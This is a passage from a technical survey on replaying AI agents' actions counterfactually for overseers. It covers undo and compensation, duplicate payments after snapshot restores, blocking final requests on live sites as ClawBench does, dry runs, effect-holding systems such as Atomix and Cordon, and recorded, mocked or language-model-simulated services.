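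Undoing an agent's action can also erase changes that others made later. Suppose the shop has ten lamps in stock, the agent orders one, and another customer then buys two, which leaves seven. Resetting the stock to ten would wrongly count the two lamps the other customer bought. The correct repair is to add one back, which gives eight. Gray suggested that in such cases a system log the change instead of the old and new values, so that it can undo one transaction without undoing a later one, but he noted that nobody knew how widely this would work.

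Waghmare and Sufi tested the same danger with files and databases. They let an agent's tool edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the file from the copy saved before the first edit. The second writer's work disappeared in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits kept the second writer's work, but a person had to decide when both edits touched the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed.

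### Output that people have already seen

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes the most thorough attempt to rewind a service while people were using it, a mail system that lets administrators undo mistakes such as misconfiguring a spam filter and losing a day's messages. The administrator rewinds the server's entire storage to a time before the mistake, repairs the fault, and replays everything that users and outside senders did in the meantime. To make the replay possible, a program between the users and the server records the intent of each request, for example "delete this particular message", so that the repaired server can carry it out again.

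The replay will often produce different results from the original, which is the purpose of the repair. This causes problems only when someone has already seen the earlier result. For example, a user may have read a message that the corrected filter now removes. To detect such cases, the system stores a fingerprint of whatever it shows to users and compares it with what the replay produces. If a message or folder that a user saw is missing or altered, the system usually puts a note in the mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. If a replayed request refers to a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute under "Lost&Found".

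Users also act on what they see. Someone may have deleted a message after reading it, and the replay may now produce a different text. Because the user might no longer want to delete the message, Brown and Patterson's system cancels the deletion and informs the user. It handles failed requests just as cautiously. If a user tried to create a folder with a forbidden name, saw an error and chose another name, the replay does not create the first folder, even if the repaired server would now allow it, because the user has already responded to the error.

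Incoming mail allows more freedom, because a sender learns of a failure only when a bounce message arrives. The system delays the final bounce, typically by four hours, and meanwhile tells the sender that delivery has failed and that it will keep trying. An administrator who fixes the server within that time can still deliver the message. After the final bounce, the system does not deliver it, because nobody knows what the sender has done in response.

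Explanatory notes work well enough for administrators, since users already accept them from virus filters, but they would ruin a counterfactual comparison. A note apologising for the refund and asking the customer to disregard it would tell her about an event that the alternative branch is supposed to lack. The point at which Brown and Patterson stop replaying does carry over. Once a person has learned an outcome, that person's later requests belong to the branch in which it happened. If the customer thanked the shop for her refund, the experimenter cannot reuse her message in the branch where the agent asks for a photo.

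### Grading agents' tools by reversibility

In 2026 researchers began to apply these distinctions to the tools that AI agents call. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes and assign one to each of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. They aim to decide which actions an agent may take without asking. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, so Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every tool in classes R1 and R2, and gave a class to 148 of them.

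| Class | Meaning | Tools in the registry | Draft labels in the sample | Reviewer's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | 333 | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | Restorable exactly | 31 | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 65 |

By the draft labels, 203 of the tools change something, 115 of them (57%) irreversibly. Only R0 and R1 would satisfy premise 2. The registry lists 31 tools as R1 (exactly restorable), but when Sufi reviewed a sample, only two tools in it received that rating. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower.

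The review does not settle which ratings are right, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and, for most of the tools, only approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. One cause of the disagreement is that the registry grades a change by whether someone can reverse the change itself, even if the tool also notifies people about it. A reviewer who counts possible notifications will choose a higher class. Counting them is better for an experimenter, because removing a calendar entry does not take back the notification sent to a colleague.

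Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the recommended undo procedures work. In Git, which records versions of a software project, the command that undoes the latest commit restored everything they measured in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it restored the files and history but not the markers of the unfinished merge. In the database SQLite, creating a table with automatically numbered rows and then deleting it left behind an empty internal table. Neither difference is likely to matter to a business, but an experimenter who compared only the visible files and tables would miss both. The tests covered six tools chosen to probe particular claims, so they do not show how often undo procedures fail in general.

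Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a similar scale to stop agents before they act. For each proposed action their program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation loses points for whatever it fails to recover, and an action that uses something up or has an effect on an outside party scores 0. The whole sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

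score of sequence = lowest score of any step in it

If restoring the shop's database scores 1, charging back the refund scores 0.7 and taking back the email scores 0, the sequence gets the lowest score, 0. An average would give 0.57 and suggest that the shop had undone more than half of the damage. The minimum is the better rule for replay because a single email that the customer has read is enough to break premise 2. The scores depend on hand-written labels, and Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery would succeed.

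Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offer any rollback mechanism, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong. The count of 27 combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, and Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer still. They call their counts scoping estimates, not a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and recovery, so their collection probably over-represents it.

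### When only the agent goes back

In the cases so far, the experimenter knew about the first run and tried to clean up after it, but often nobody does. Many agent frameworks save snapshots automatically and return to the latest one after a crash. This restores the agent's earlier state but doesn't undo its effects on anything else.

Payment services have a standard protection against repeated requests. A program attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request, and the service stores the key with its response. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored response instead of paying again. Gray described a forerunner in 1981, when he proposed numbering postponed real actions so that a system recovering from a crash could discard duplicates.

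The protection works only if the program sends the same request again. An ordinary program usually does, because it runs the same code on the same data. A language model writes the request anew and may change it. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random identifier, attaches it to the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed response and crashes. The framework restores the snapshot from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it generates a new identifier and sends the transfer again. The bank has never seen this identifier, so it pays Bob another $500 and records the payments as two ordinary transfers.

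Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. They restored a snapshot from just before the payment in ten runs, and all ten produced a duplicate payment. Ten runs without a restore produced none. Ten trials of one set-up are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a true rate of 70% would still give ten out of ten about 3% of the time. The difference between the two sets of runs does show that the restore caused the duplicates.

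Users and developers of 12 agent frameworks have also reported related problems. Users of CrewAI reported emails going out twice, and users of n8n reported repeated charges after a retry. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often, and some involve repeated calls without any restore.

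The failure occurred partly because the agent created the identifier after the snapshot. If it had created the identifier earlier, the restored agent would still have had it and could have reused it. The harness could also have derived an identifier from the order number without involving the model. Either change should prevent a second payment when the agent repeats the same request. Neither would help if the model changed the amount or the recipient, which can happen even at temperature zero.

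A replay experiment deliberately repeats actions, so it has the same problem. Canale and Soulis could repeat the agent's original action five times without paying out real money because their shop was simulated. If they had used a real payment service with a new identifier each time, the customer would have received five more refunds, totalling £480.

Zheng and colleagues propose a program, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as identifiers and times, and compares those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the logged response and sends nothing to the service. If the meaning differs, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier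 one, and requires the agent to declare a new branch before continuing.

Returning the logged response lets an experimenter rerun the control without repeating the payment. The agent can issue its £80 refund as often as the experiment requires and receive the bank's real response each time, but the bank pays only once. This helps much less with the alternative action. A half refund of £40 differs from the logged refund, so the agent has to declare a new branch. The request then goes to the bank, whose only ledger already includes the £80 payment, because the branch separates the two courses of events only in the agent's log.

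The replay would also depend heavily on the model that compares the calls. If it mistook the half refund for a repeat of the full one, the agent would receive confirmation of a payment it had not requested, and the error would affect the rest of the alternative branch. Zheng and colleagues name misclassification as a risk, but they did not implement ACRFence, so they have no figures for how often it would happen.

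## Live services with the final request blocked

An experimenter who cannot undo a payment can instead prevent it. The agent uses the real service as usual, but a program blocks the committing request, the message that makes an order, payment or submission take effect. On a shopping site, for example, the agent sees the real pages and prices up to its last step, and nobody has to reverse an order afterwards.

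### How ClawBench captures the request

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites.

1. A person completes the task in a recorded browser, and the researchers mark the committing request. The mark consists of a pattern for the web address, the type of request and the fields it must contain.
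2. An agent receives the same task, with an invented identity, a new email address and a fresh browser. It has 30 minutes on the live site.
3. A browser extension records the agent's actions while a connected program watches outgoing traffic. When a request matches the mark, the program saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.
4. A judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's recording and the captured request with the person's, and passes or fails the run.

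In the human reference runs, the program blocked every marked request that the person reached and never blocked an ordinary page load by mistake. However, an agent may take a different route from the person, and a pattern can match too soon. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had put a cleanser and a serum in the basket and was typing the delivery address when the recording ended. The pattern had matched a preliminary message that the checkout page sent while the address fields were still empty. Zhang and colleagues count this as the agent failing to finish. But according to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* page, a match also stops the agent, so the early match may itself have ended the run. In a comparison of two branches, an action that led through such a page would look worse than it was.

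The captured request can reveal errors that the agent does not report. When Sonnet 4.6 tried to order from McDonald's through the delivery service DoorDash, it concluded that both items in its basket were correct, but its checkout request lacked the basket's identifier and would not have placed an order.

Judging whether a run succeeded is harder than capturing a request. Of Sonnet 4.6's 153 runs, the judge passed 51 and a human reviewer passed 53, and they agreed on 143. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewer passed 13, and they agreed on 130 (85%). However, they passed none of the same GPT-5.4 runs, since the 23 disagreements equal the judge's 10 passes plus the reviewer's 13. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have agreed with the reviewer more often, on 140.

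### How far agents get

Zhang and colleagues first tested eight models. Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 26.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Many failed runs stopped at the final confirmation page, and others never got past a site's bot defences.

Later results are much higher. With a different harness on the same 153 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.4% and Sonnet 4.6 rose to 56.9%, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation. Much of the original failure rate therefore came from the harness and not the model. In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6 written advice distilled from recordings of people using browsers, and its success rate on 152 of the tasks rose from 32.9% to 68.4%. That score isn't directly comparable with the others because the model had extra help. AI companies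 have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

The project has also added 130 newer tasks, which TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard scores in two stages, first by whether a request matched the marked final request and then by whether its contents did what the user asked. Claude Opus 4.7 made a matching request in 71 of the 130 tasks. A judge passed 58 of those requests when told to accept anything that did not contradict the instruction, but only 32 when told to reject anything ambiguous. Even when the exact request is available, the measured success rate therefore depends heavily on how the judge treats missing or unclear details.

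Often the judge had no captured request to assess. In the first tests, it passed 215 of 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block, so at least 104 passed without triggering it. One reason is that the judge accepts some runs that stop at an unavoidable obstacle, such as a phone check. Another is that some tasks end at a payment page and the agent has no valid card. For these tasks, the documentation describes a blocking pattern that deliberately never matches a request, so the judge has to rely on the recording. Presumably the lack of a valid card prevents a real order.

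### What the method excludes and what it lets through

Blocking one request is enough only if nothing else the agent does is irreversible. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with several irreversible writes along the way, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and payments that could not be safely intercepted. They also left out tasks that require a phone code or government ID. The refund agent's full job would not qualify, because it sends a refund instruction and then an email. An experimenter could block the refund, but the run would end before the agent wrote to the customer.

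Everything before the block still reaches the live site, including page loads, searches, sign-ins and, in some tasks, the creation of an account. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 requests, besides the blocked ones, of types that can change data on a server. About 57% went to advertising and tracking companies, and another 41.5% were security checks or lookups. Logins made up 0.7%, and changes to shopping baskets or sessions 0.2%. The researchers inspected a further 464 requests containing words such as "checkout" or "payment" and found none that completed an irreversible action.

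Harmless requests can still affect a later run, because the site may keep a record of a new account, a full basket or a failed bot check. Using a fresh browser and a new email address for each run makes it harder for the site to link the runs, although the invented customer's name and postal address stay the same. The site itself may also change between runs.

Blocking satisfies premise 2, that the first run left nothing behind in the outside world, only if the experimenter also blocks the final request in the original run. Blocking the request in a replay cannot undo a refund the agent has already issued, so the method is better suited to planned experiments than to investigating what an agent has already done.

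### Dry runs and test modes

Some services offer a dry-run option, which processes a request without carrying it out. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can put a proposed change through its usual checks and return the result it would have saved, without saving it. The agent gets a response from the real service, which it would not get if the request were blocked. How much the response reveals depends on what the service checks in advance. The dry-run option for Amazon's virtual machines reports whether the caller has permission to perform an action, but a permitted action could still fail.

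A payment provider's test mode is a separate version of the service in which no money moves. Stripe, for example, publishes test card numbers that trigger particular results, such as a successful payment or a decline for insufficient funds. The agent receives a complete response and can continue to later steps, including those that follow a decline. Because the experimenter chooses the result by choosing the card number, the test can show how the agent would handle a declined card, but not whether the customer's bank would have declined it.

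Test mode also uses separate records. The customer's £80 purchase exists only in the live system, so the experimenter has to create a matching test payment before the agent can refund it. The new payment has none of the customer's history, so the test would not reproduce a response that depended on earlier refunds or a fraud score.

### Holding effects until the task is finished

Two systems from 2026 hold back an agent's outside actions, instead of discarding them, to protect users from agents' mistakes. An experimenter could use them for a replay by running the alternative branch and cancelling it before anything is sent.

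*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) places a small adapter around each tool and assigns every effect to a class. Reversible effects happen at once, and Atomix compensates for them if the task fails. It holds effects that can wait, such as writes to local files, and irreversible ones, such as emails. While an email is held, the agent receives a notice that the message is queued. Atomix releases the held effects once the task is complete and no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go out immediately, but the email waits. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

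To test the gate, the researchers cancelled tasks in five ways, including tool failures and timeouts, and counted emails that should not have been sent. Atomix released none of the 500 invalid emails and all 500 valid ones. A system that relied on compensation leaked 80% of the invalid emails. When the researchers deliberately misclassified emails, Atomix leaked 60%.

If a shop labelled refunds as reversible, Atomix would send them immediately, and the customer would see the money even if the experimenter later cancelled the branch. For replay, an experimenter would therefore need to label as irreversible any action that an outsider can notice.

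*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks the task as a whole before releasing any of its effects. It applies file changes to a separate copy of the workspace, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results each action drew on. Suppose an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks acceptable alone, but the record connects the secret to the message, so Cordon can block it.

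Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues built, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time. But they designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they did not anticipate. Cordon also covers only operations routed through it, so an unsupported plugin could bypass it. In a separate test of recovery from failed steps, the task could continue after all 15 of Cordon's rollbacks. Resetting and cleaning the workspace with Git let the task continue in 12 of 15 cases, and the other three failed because Git did not restore some file permissions. Unrestored permissions would also violate premise 1, that the restored inside state is complete.

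Holding effects lets an experimenter study tasks with several irreversible steps, which ClawBench excludes. However, later steps then depend on an invented response. An agent that is told its refund is queued may tell the customer to expect the money soon, when the real payment service might have rejected the refund immediately.

*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar technique with human participants on Reddit. Its browser extension intercepts votes and comments on altered posts and stores them for the study instead of sending them to Reddit. When a participant votes, the extension changes the displayed vote so that the page appears to respond. In a study, 219 participants rated altered posts about as realistic as authentic ones. The study did not isolate the effect of the intercepted votes, and other Reddit users could not reply to the intercepted comments because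 they were never posted.

### Where the alternative branch ends

A replay that blocks the final request shows what would have happened only up to that point. The experimenter never sees a declined card, an out-of-stock notice, a confirmation or a person's reply.

In the refund example, blocking irreversible requests in both branches from the start would have left the overseer with no common outcome to compare. The original branch would have ended with an instruction to refund £80. The alternative branch would have ended one step after the snapshot, with a blocked email asking the customer for a photo, because sending that email is also irreversible.

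| Question | Can the blocked replay answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was the refund for the right order and amount? | Yes, from the captured request |
| Did the email ask the right customer for the right photo? | Yes, from the captured email |
| Would the payment service have accepted the refund? | No |
| Would the customer have sent a photo, complained or given up? | No |
| Would the agent have offered a smaller refund after seeing the photo? | No, because no photo arrives |
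| Would asking for a photo have saved the shop money? | No |

Blocking is more useful when both branches lead to the same kind of request. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the agent would have chosen the right refund if it had first read the returns policy. Both branches end with a request to issue a refund, so the overseer can compare the amounts. Running each branch several times shows how often the agent would have sent a correct request.

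To get from correct requests to good outcomes, the overseer needs one more quantity. Let c(a) be the share of runs in which action *a* leads to a correct request, and let q(a) be the share of those correct requests that the payment service settles the same day. If success means a correct refund on the same day, then

success rate of *a* = c(a) × q(a)

The blocked replay measures only c(a), the share of requests that are correct after action a. Suppose 60% of requests are correct when the agent skips the policy (A) and 90% when it reads it (B). If the service settles 95% of correct requests in both cases, the success rates are 57% and 85.5%, so reading the policy is better. In general, if q, the share of correct requests that the service settles, is above zero and the same for both actions, the action with the higher c(a) also has the higher success rate.

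But the policy may lead the agent to offer more partial refunds, which the service might review by hand. If the service settles only 60% of B's correct requests the same day, B's success rate falls to 54%, below A's 57%. The blocked replay would still show correct requests in 60% of runs for A and 90% for B. To decide between the actions, the overseer would need other evidence of how the service handles partial refunds, such as the shop's records of earlier ones.

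## Recorded, scripted and generated responses in place of real services

A stand-in for a real service lets a replay continue where blocking the request would end it. The agent can receive confirmation of a refund, update the shop's database and write to the customer, while no money moves. The stand-in's responses may come from a recording of the real service, a script a developer wrote in advance or a language model. In each case, the comparison depends on premise 3, that services in the replay respond to the alternative action as the real ones would.

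### Recording a service and playing it back

Record-and-replay works in three stages.

1. Capture: during the original run, a program called a proxy sits between the agent and the service. It forwards each request, passes back the response and saves both.
2. Match: during the replay, the experimenter disconnects the agent from the internet. When the agent sends a request, the proxy looks for the same request in the recording.
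3. Return: if the proxy finds the request, it sends the agent the saved response.

Most services encrypt their traffic, so the proxy needs a way to read it. *WAREX* (2025), a tool for testing how reliably web agents work, installs the proxy's security certificate in the agent's sandbox so that programs there trust the proxy. The proxy can then decrypt each message and encrypt it again before sending it on. The experimenter also has to route every program's traffic through the proxy, or some requests will go straight to the real service.

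The technique is older than language-model agents. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues applied it to web agents in *World of Bits* (2017). Crowdworkers wrote questions about real websites and demonstrated how to find the answers there. The researchers saved the web traffic to create an offline approximation of each site, so that later runs would load the same content. *Parallel Performance-Energy Predictive Modeling of Browsers* (2020) used Google's Web Page Replay to test a browser, because advertisements and frequent updates could change a live page between two consecutive visits.

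Matching a request to a recorded one is hard because two requests that mean the same thing often differ in details such as the time or a session token. *Weblica* (2026) builds training environments for web agents from recorded sites. An agent first browses a site while the system records everything. The system then plays the session back, compares each request it fails to match with the most similar recorded one, and writes rules for that site to ignore the parts that changed between visits. It also makes up responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as those to analytics services. Finally, it tests the rules with the network cut off.

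In the refund example, a rule can safely ignore the time and the idempotency key, but not the amount. The experimenter therefore has to know which differences matter to the service, usually without having seen its code.

A recorded web page can also behave differently from the live one. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) counted the calls that pages' scripts made to the browser. When pages ran from common web archives, the calls differed from the baseline by an average of 13%, because the scripts depended on live exchanges with a server. The paper's method reduced the difference to 0.7% by storing the browser's activity instead of running the page again. This works well for studying what happened, but it doesn't let an agent click on something else.

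### Mocks, stubs and service virtualization

A developer writes a mock's responses in advance, such as "succeeded" for a refund on a particular order, so a mock doesn't need a recording. The simplest kind, usually called a stub, gives the same response every time. Tools such as Prism generate stubs from a formal description of a service's requests and responses. Zhang (2026) points out in *MIRAGE* that such a stub copies the form of a service but not its behavior. For example, a payment stub approves every well-formed charge, whatever the card or the amount.

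Neither a stub nor a simple recording keeps track of what the agent has changed. Suppose the agent checks the order, issues the refund and checks the order again. If the stand-in stores one response per request, the second check returns the first result, which shows no refund, and the agent might issue another. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier training system for this flaw, since its cached responses hid every change the agent made.

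Service virtualization imitates a whole service, including its protocol and some of its state. A virtual payment service might keep a small ledger, add an £80 refund to it and show the refund when the agent checks again. Developers can write the ledger's rules themselves or derive them from recorded traffic. Another technique finds the recorded request most similar to the new one and copies values from the new request into the old response. If the agent requested a £40 refund, this technique would take the recorded response to the £80 refund and change the amount. The edited response looks right, but it still reflects the service's decision about the £80 refund.

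### The request that nobody recorded

A recording covers only the original branch, the one that happened. The alternative action usually leads, eventually, to a request that the recording doesn't contain. Suppose again that the customer's photo shows minor damage and the agent orders a half refund of £40. (Premise 4 covers whether she would have sent a photo.) The recording contains only one refund request, which was for £80 and succeeded. The stand-in must therefore fail, return the closest recorded response or invent one.

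If the replay fails because the agent makes a request that was not recorded, the agent sees an error that the real service would not have produced. It may try again, apologise to the customer or hand the case to a colleague. The experimenter can at least see the failure in the log and discard the run, but discarding such runs biases the comparison, because in the remaining runs the agent happened to make only recorded requests, such as one for a full refund.

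If the agent requests a £40 payment and the stand-in returns the nearest recording, the agent receives confirmation of £80. It may then conclude that it has overpaid, or pass the wrong figure on to the customer. If the stand-in generates a response instead, it will probably confirm the £40, and the log will look normal even if the real service would have held the payment for review.

To see how this affects the comparison, count a run as a success if the customer gets the right refund the same day and the shop's records match. Suppose that after the original action (A) the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and that the recording reproduces this exactly. After the photo request (B), the agent would succeed in 95% of runs if the service paid the £40 at once, and in none if it held the payment. The mistaken £80 confirmation would cause enough failures to reduce the success rate to 50%.

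| Response to the £40 request | Measured success rate of B | Error if the real service would have paid at once | Error if it would have held the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| The recorded £80 confirmation | 0.50 | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| An invented £40 confirmation | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |

The error for A is zero, so the whole error in the comparison, b(B) − b(A), comes from B. With the invented confirmation, asking for a photo appears better by 5 points. If the real service would have held the payment, asking is worse by 90 points. The measured rate is the same in both cases.

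The error for A won't always be zero, because a language model may look up something it did not look up the first time, and so send an unrecorded request in the original branch too. This will usually happen less often than in the alternative branch, where the overseer has changed the course of events.

Horowitz and Heer (2026) describe the same obstacle in *ShellVis*, which presents a tool that runs shell scripts safely while a programmer is still writing them. They could imitate changes to files, but they considered it impossible to simulate requests to arbitrary servers, because nobody can anticipate the responses in general. They suggest, but have not tested, pausing the script so the programmer can type in the expected response. An overseer who knows the payment service well could do this for one refund. The alternative branch would then depend on the overseer's guess, though others could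 easily see and dispute it.

### Stale responses, missing side effects and unknown rules

Even when a stand-in has a response ready, that response may be wrong for the alternative branch. A recording preserves the service as it was at the time, which is partly an advantage when the question is about the past, but the alternative branch may take longer than the original. If the customer takes three days to send her photo and the agent then checks whether the supplier has a replacement, the recording still shows one in stock, although someone else may have bought it by then.

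A mock can also become stale when the real service changes its rules and the mock still follows the old ones. Developers can catch some of these changes with contract tests, which check that the real service still gives the agreed response to a given request. As Zhang notes, these tests cover only the interactions that someone anticipated.

Many calls also have effects beyond the response. For example, when an agent creates an invoice, a real billing service may email it to the customer. A mock that only returns an invoice number sends no email, even to a simulated mailbox. An agent that checks the mailbox may conclude that the customer has no invoice and send one, which would be a duplicate if the real service had already emailed it. A recording can have the same gap, because a proxy between the agent and the billing service does not capture what the service sends to anyone else. If the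 agent creates an invoice only in the alternative branch, the mistake appears only there.

The hardest omissions to find are rules the mock's author did not know about. Sock Shop, a demonstration shop that developers use to test software, declines any charge above $100. Zhang sent a charge of $100.01 to two stand-ins built from recorded traffic, and both approved it because the recordings contained no declines. Documentation doesn't reliably fill such gaps. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, found it insufficient for building simulated tools because it often omits implicit constraints and error handling. The payment service in the refund example might hold all partial refunds for review without disclosing this to the shop.

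### A language model in place of the service

A language model can respond to any request, including one that nobody recorded. Typically, the model receives the agent's request, the calls made so far and whatever the experimenter knows about the service, then writes a response. The results depend heavily on what information the model receives.

Zhang tested this with 110 scenarios in three small shop systems. Two were public demonstrations, and the third was unpublished, so no model could have learned its code in training. Zhang sent the same calls to each real service and to several stand-ins, then compared the responses. A full match required the same status codes, the same structure and acceptable values, such as the right amount or error message.

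| Stand-in | Same structure | Full match |
|---|---|---|
| Record-and-replay | 11% | 0% |
| Rules derived from recordings | 13% | 1% |
| Nearest recording with new values filled in | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| Language model with the source code | 99% | 93% |

The first two rows look worse than they should because, for the two public systems, the recordings contained no response bodies, so those methods had no real values to return. The third method had real responses and still reached only 7%. Zhang also chose many scenarios that ordinary traffic seldom covers, such as errors and boundary cases. The table is therefore a fair guide to counterfactual replay, which also involves requests that nobody recorded, but it doesn't show how often recordings fail in everyday testing.

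The shop in the refund example can't read its payment provider's source code, so the 18% is more relevant to it than the 93%. A stronger model would not help much. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 together fixed only 11 of the 90 failed scenarios Zhang gave them. Showing the original model one example response for each type of request helped more, raising the full-match rate to 40%. The shop could take such examples from its own logs.

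The errors also hardly varied. Across three repeats, 26 of 28 scores stayed the same, which Zhang attributes to missing information rather than chance. An overseer who reran the alternative branch would probably get the same wrong response each time.

A model may lack the data that a response depends on, even when it has the service's source code. Without the code, the model fully matched only 9% of scenarios for Sock Shop's user service, because the responses depended on stored accounts it had no access to. Zhang's services were small, and their code was enough to reproduce most of their behavior. A payment provider's code might show how a fraud score affects a refund, but the customer's score would be in the provider's database.

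### Staying close to real responses

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit made-up responses by using recordings wherever they can. They recorded calls to 993 tools on 240 public servers, then built a simulator in which agents could train without contacting the servers. The simulator handles each call according to how closely it resembles a recorded one. The table shows how it handled 124,765 calls during testing.

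| The agent's call | What the agent receives | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to a recorded call | The recorded response | 33.1% |
| Same meaning, such as a plural search term | The recorded response | 18.4% |
| Different in a minor detail, such as the file format | A new response based on similar recordings | 13.8% |
| Different in meaning | An error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues verified that 78.9% of the responses agents received, excluding rejected calls, were byte-for-byte copies of real output. With rejected calls included, agents received real output for only 51.5% of their calls, and some of that output came from a slightly different call.

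Rejecting unfamiliar calls makes sense in training because Lu and colleagues built each task from a sequence of calls that had already worked, so a very different call is probably a mistake. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed substantially from the known solution, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. But they acknowledge that an agent that finds a different valid solution may also get an error. In a counterfactual replay, the unfamiliar call may be what the overseer wants to test. The simulator also prioritises recordings from the task's known solution, which keeps responses consistent with the expected answer but would favour the original branch in a replay.

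Lu and colleagues kept only servers that require no login and store nothing between calls, which would exclude a payment service. Unrecorded requests are a smaller problem with these servers. In one task, the agent has to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first. If an alternative branch needed the registration date of a third domain, the experimenter could look it up afterwards, because nothing the agent did would have changed it. Even with these servers, later lookups don't work for data that changes by itself, such as weather or share prices.

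### Keeping track of what the agent has changed

A stand-in for a real service has to keep track of earlier calls, such as refunds made through a payment service. Lee and colleagues tested how well a language model does this in 65 invented applications. Their simulator receives the description of the call, the user's task and the earlier calls to the same application. A separate model rated 96.0% of 26,716 responses valid. Runs averaged about 27 calls, so about one response per run was rated invalid.

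The simulator did worse on reads whose correct result depended on an earlier write. The judge accepted 88.7% of the 469 such reads. At that rate, an agent that issued a refund and then looked up the order would get a wrong result about one time in nine.

These figures come from runs that had already passed a quality filter. The applications were invented, so the judge had no real service to compare the responses with. "Valid" meant consistent with the description and with earlier calls, which is less than premise 3 requires. "Refund accepted" and "refund held for review" could both be valid responses to the £40 request, but the real service would have returned only one of them.

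Wang and colleagues compared simulated tools with a real service, the workplace application Lark. They built one version from the documentation alone. For the other, they sent real calls to Lark from test accounts, including deliberately faulty ones, and had a language model write a program that reproduced the responses. They tested both versions on 50 real interactions, half of which had succeeded. The version based on documentation matched Lark on whether the call succeeded 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing at random. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because of constraints that Lark does not have. The version based on observed calls matched Lark 94% of the time, although with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

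Before each comparison, Wang and colleagues inferred Lark's state from the record of the real interaction and gave the simulator the same state. This was a fair way to test the program's logic, but an overseer can't do the same for the half refund because there is no record of that interaction.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state before a call and the code that would process the call, then asked for both the response and the resulting changes to the state. It used 400 cases from 167 simulated environments. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the call should leave it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when the call should change it. Letting the models reason before answering raised the latter range to between 19% and 25%.

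The responses were often correct even when the state was wrong. GLM-5 gave exactly the right response in 81.7% of the cases that involved a state change, but the right state in only 21.3%. An agent using such a simulator would see a normal confirmation of a refund and have no reason to suspect that the refund was missing from the ledger.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong field made the whole state wrong. Some fields, such as the exact time of a change, are impossible to predict without running the code. These appeared in 23% to 28% of failures involving three or more changes, depending on the model. Other errors would matter more in a replay. Models often left out secondary records, such as the log entry that should accompany returned equipment, much as a mock might leave out the email that accompanies an invoice. They also invented rules. One model rejected three wildlife observations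 submitted in one call as duplicates from within the same minute, although they were made more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes.

Zhang measured 93% for a model with access to source code, but that test compared only the responses that a calling program received. Liu and colleagues also compared the stored state, so the two results need not conflict. A wrong state does no harm until a later request depends on it, so it matters most in long runs. Storing the state in an ordinary program, as Wang and colleagues do, should prevent a confirmed refund from disappearing if the program's rules are right.

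### When an approximate service is good enough

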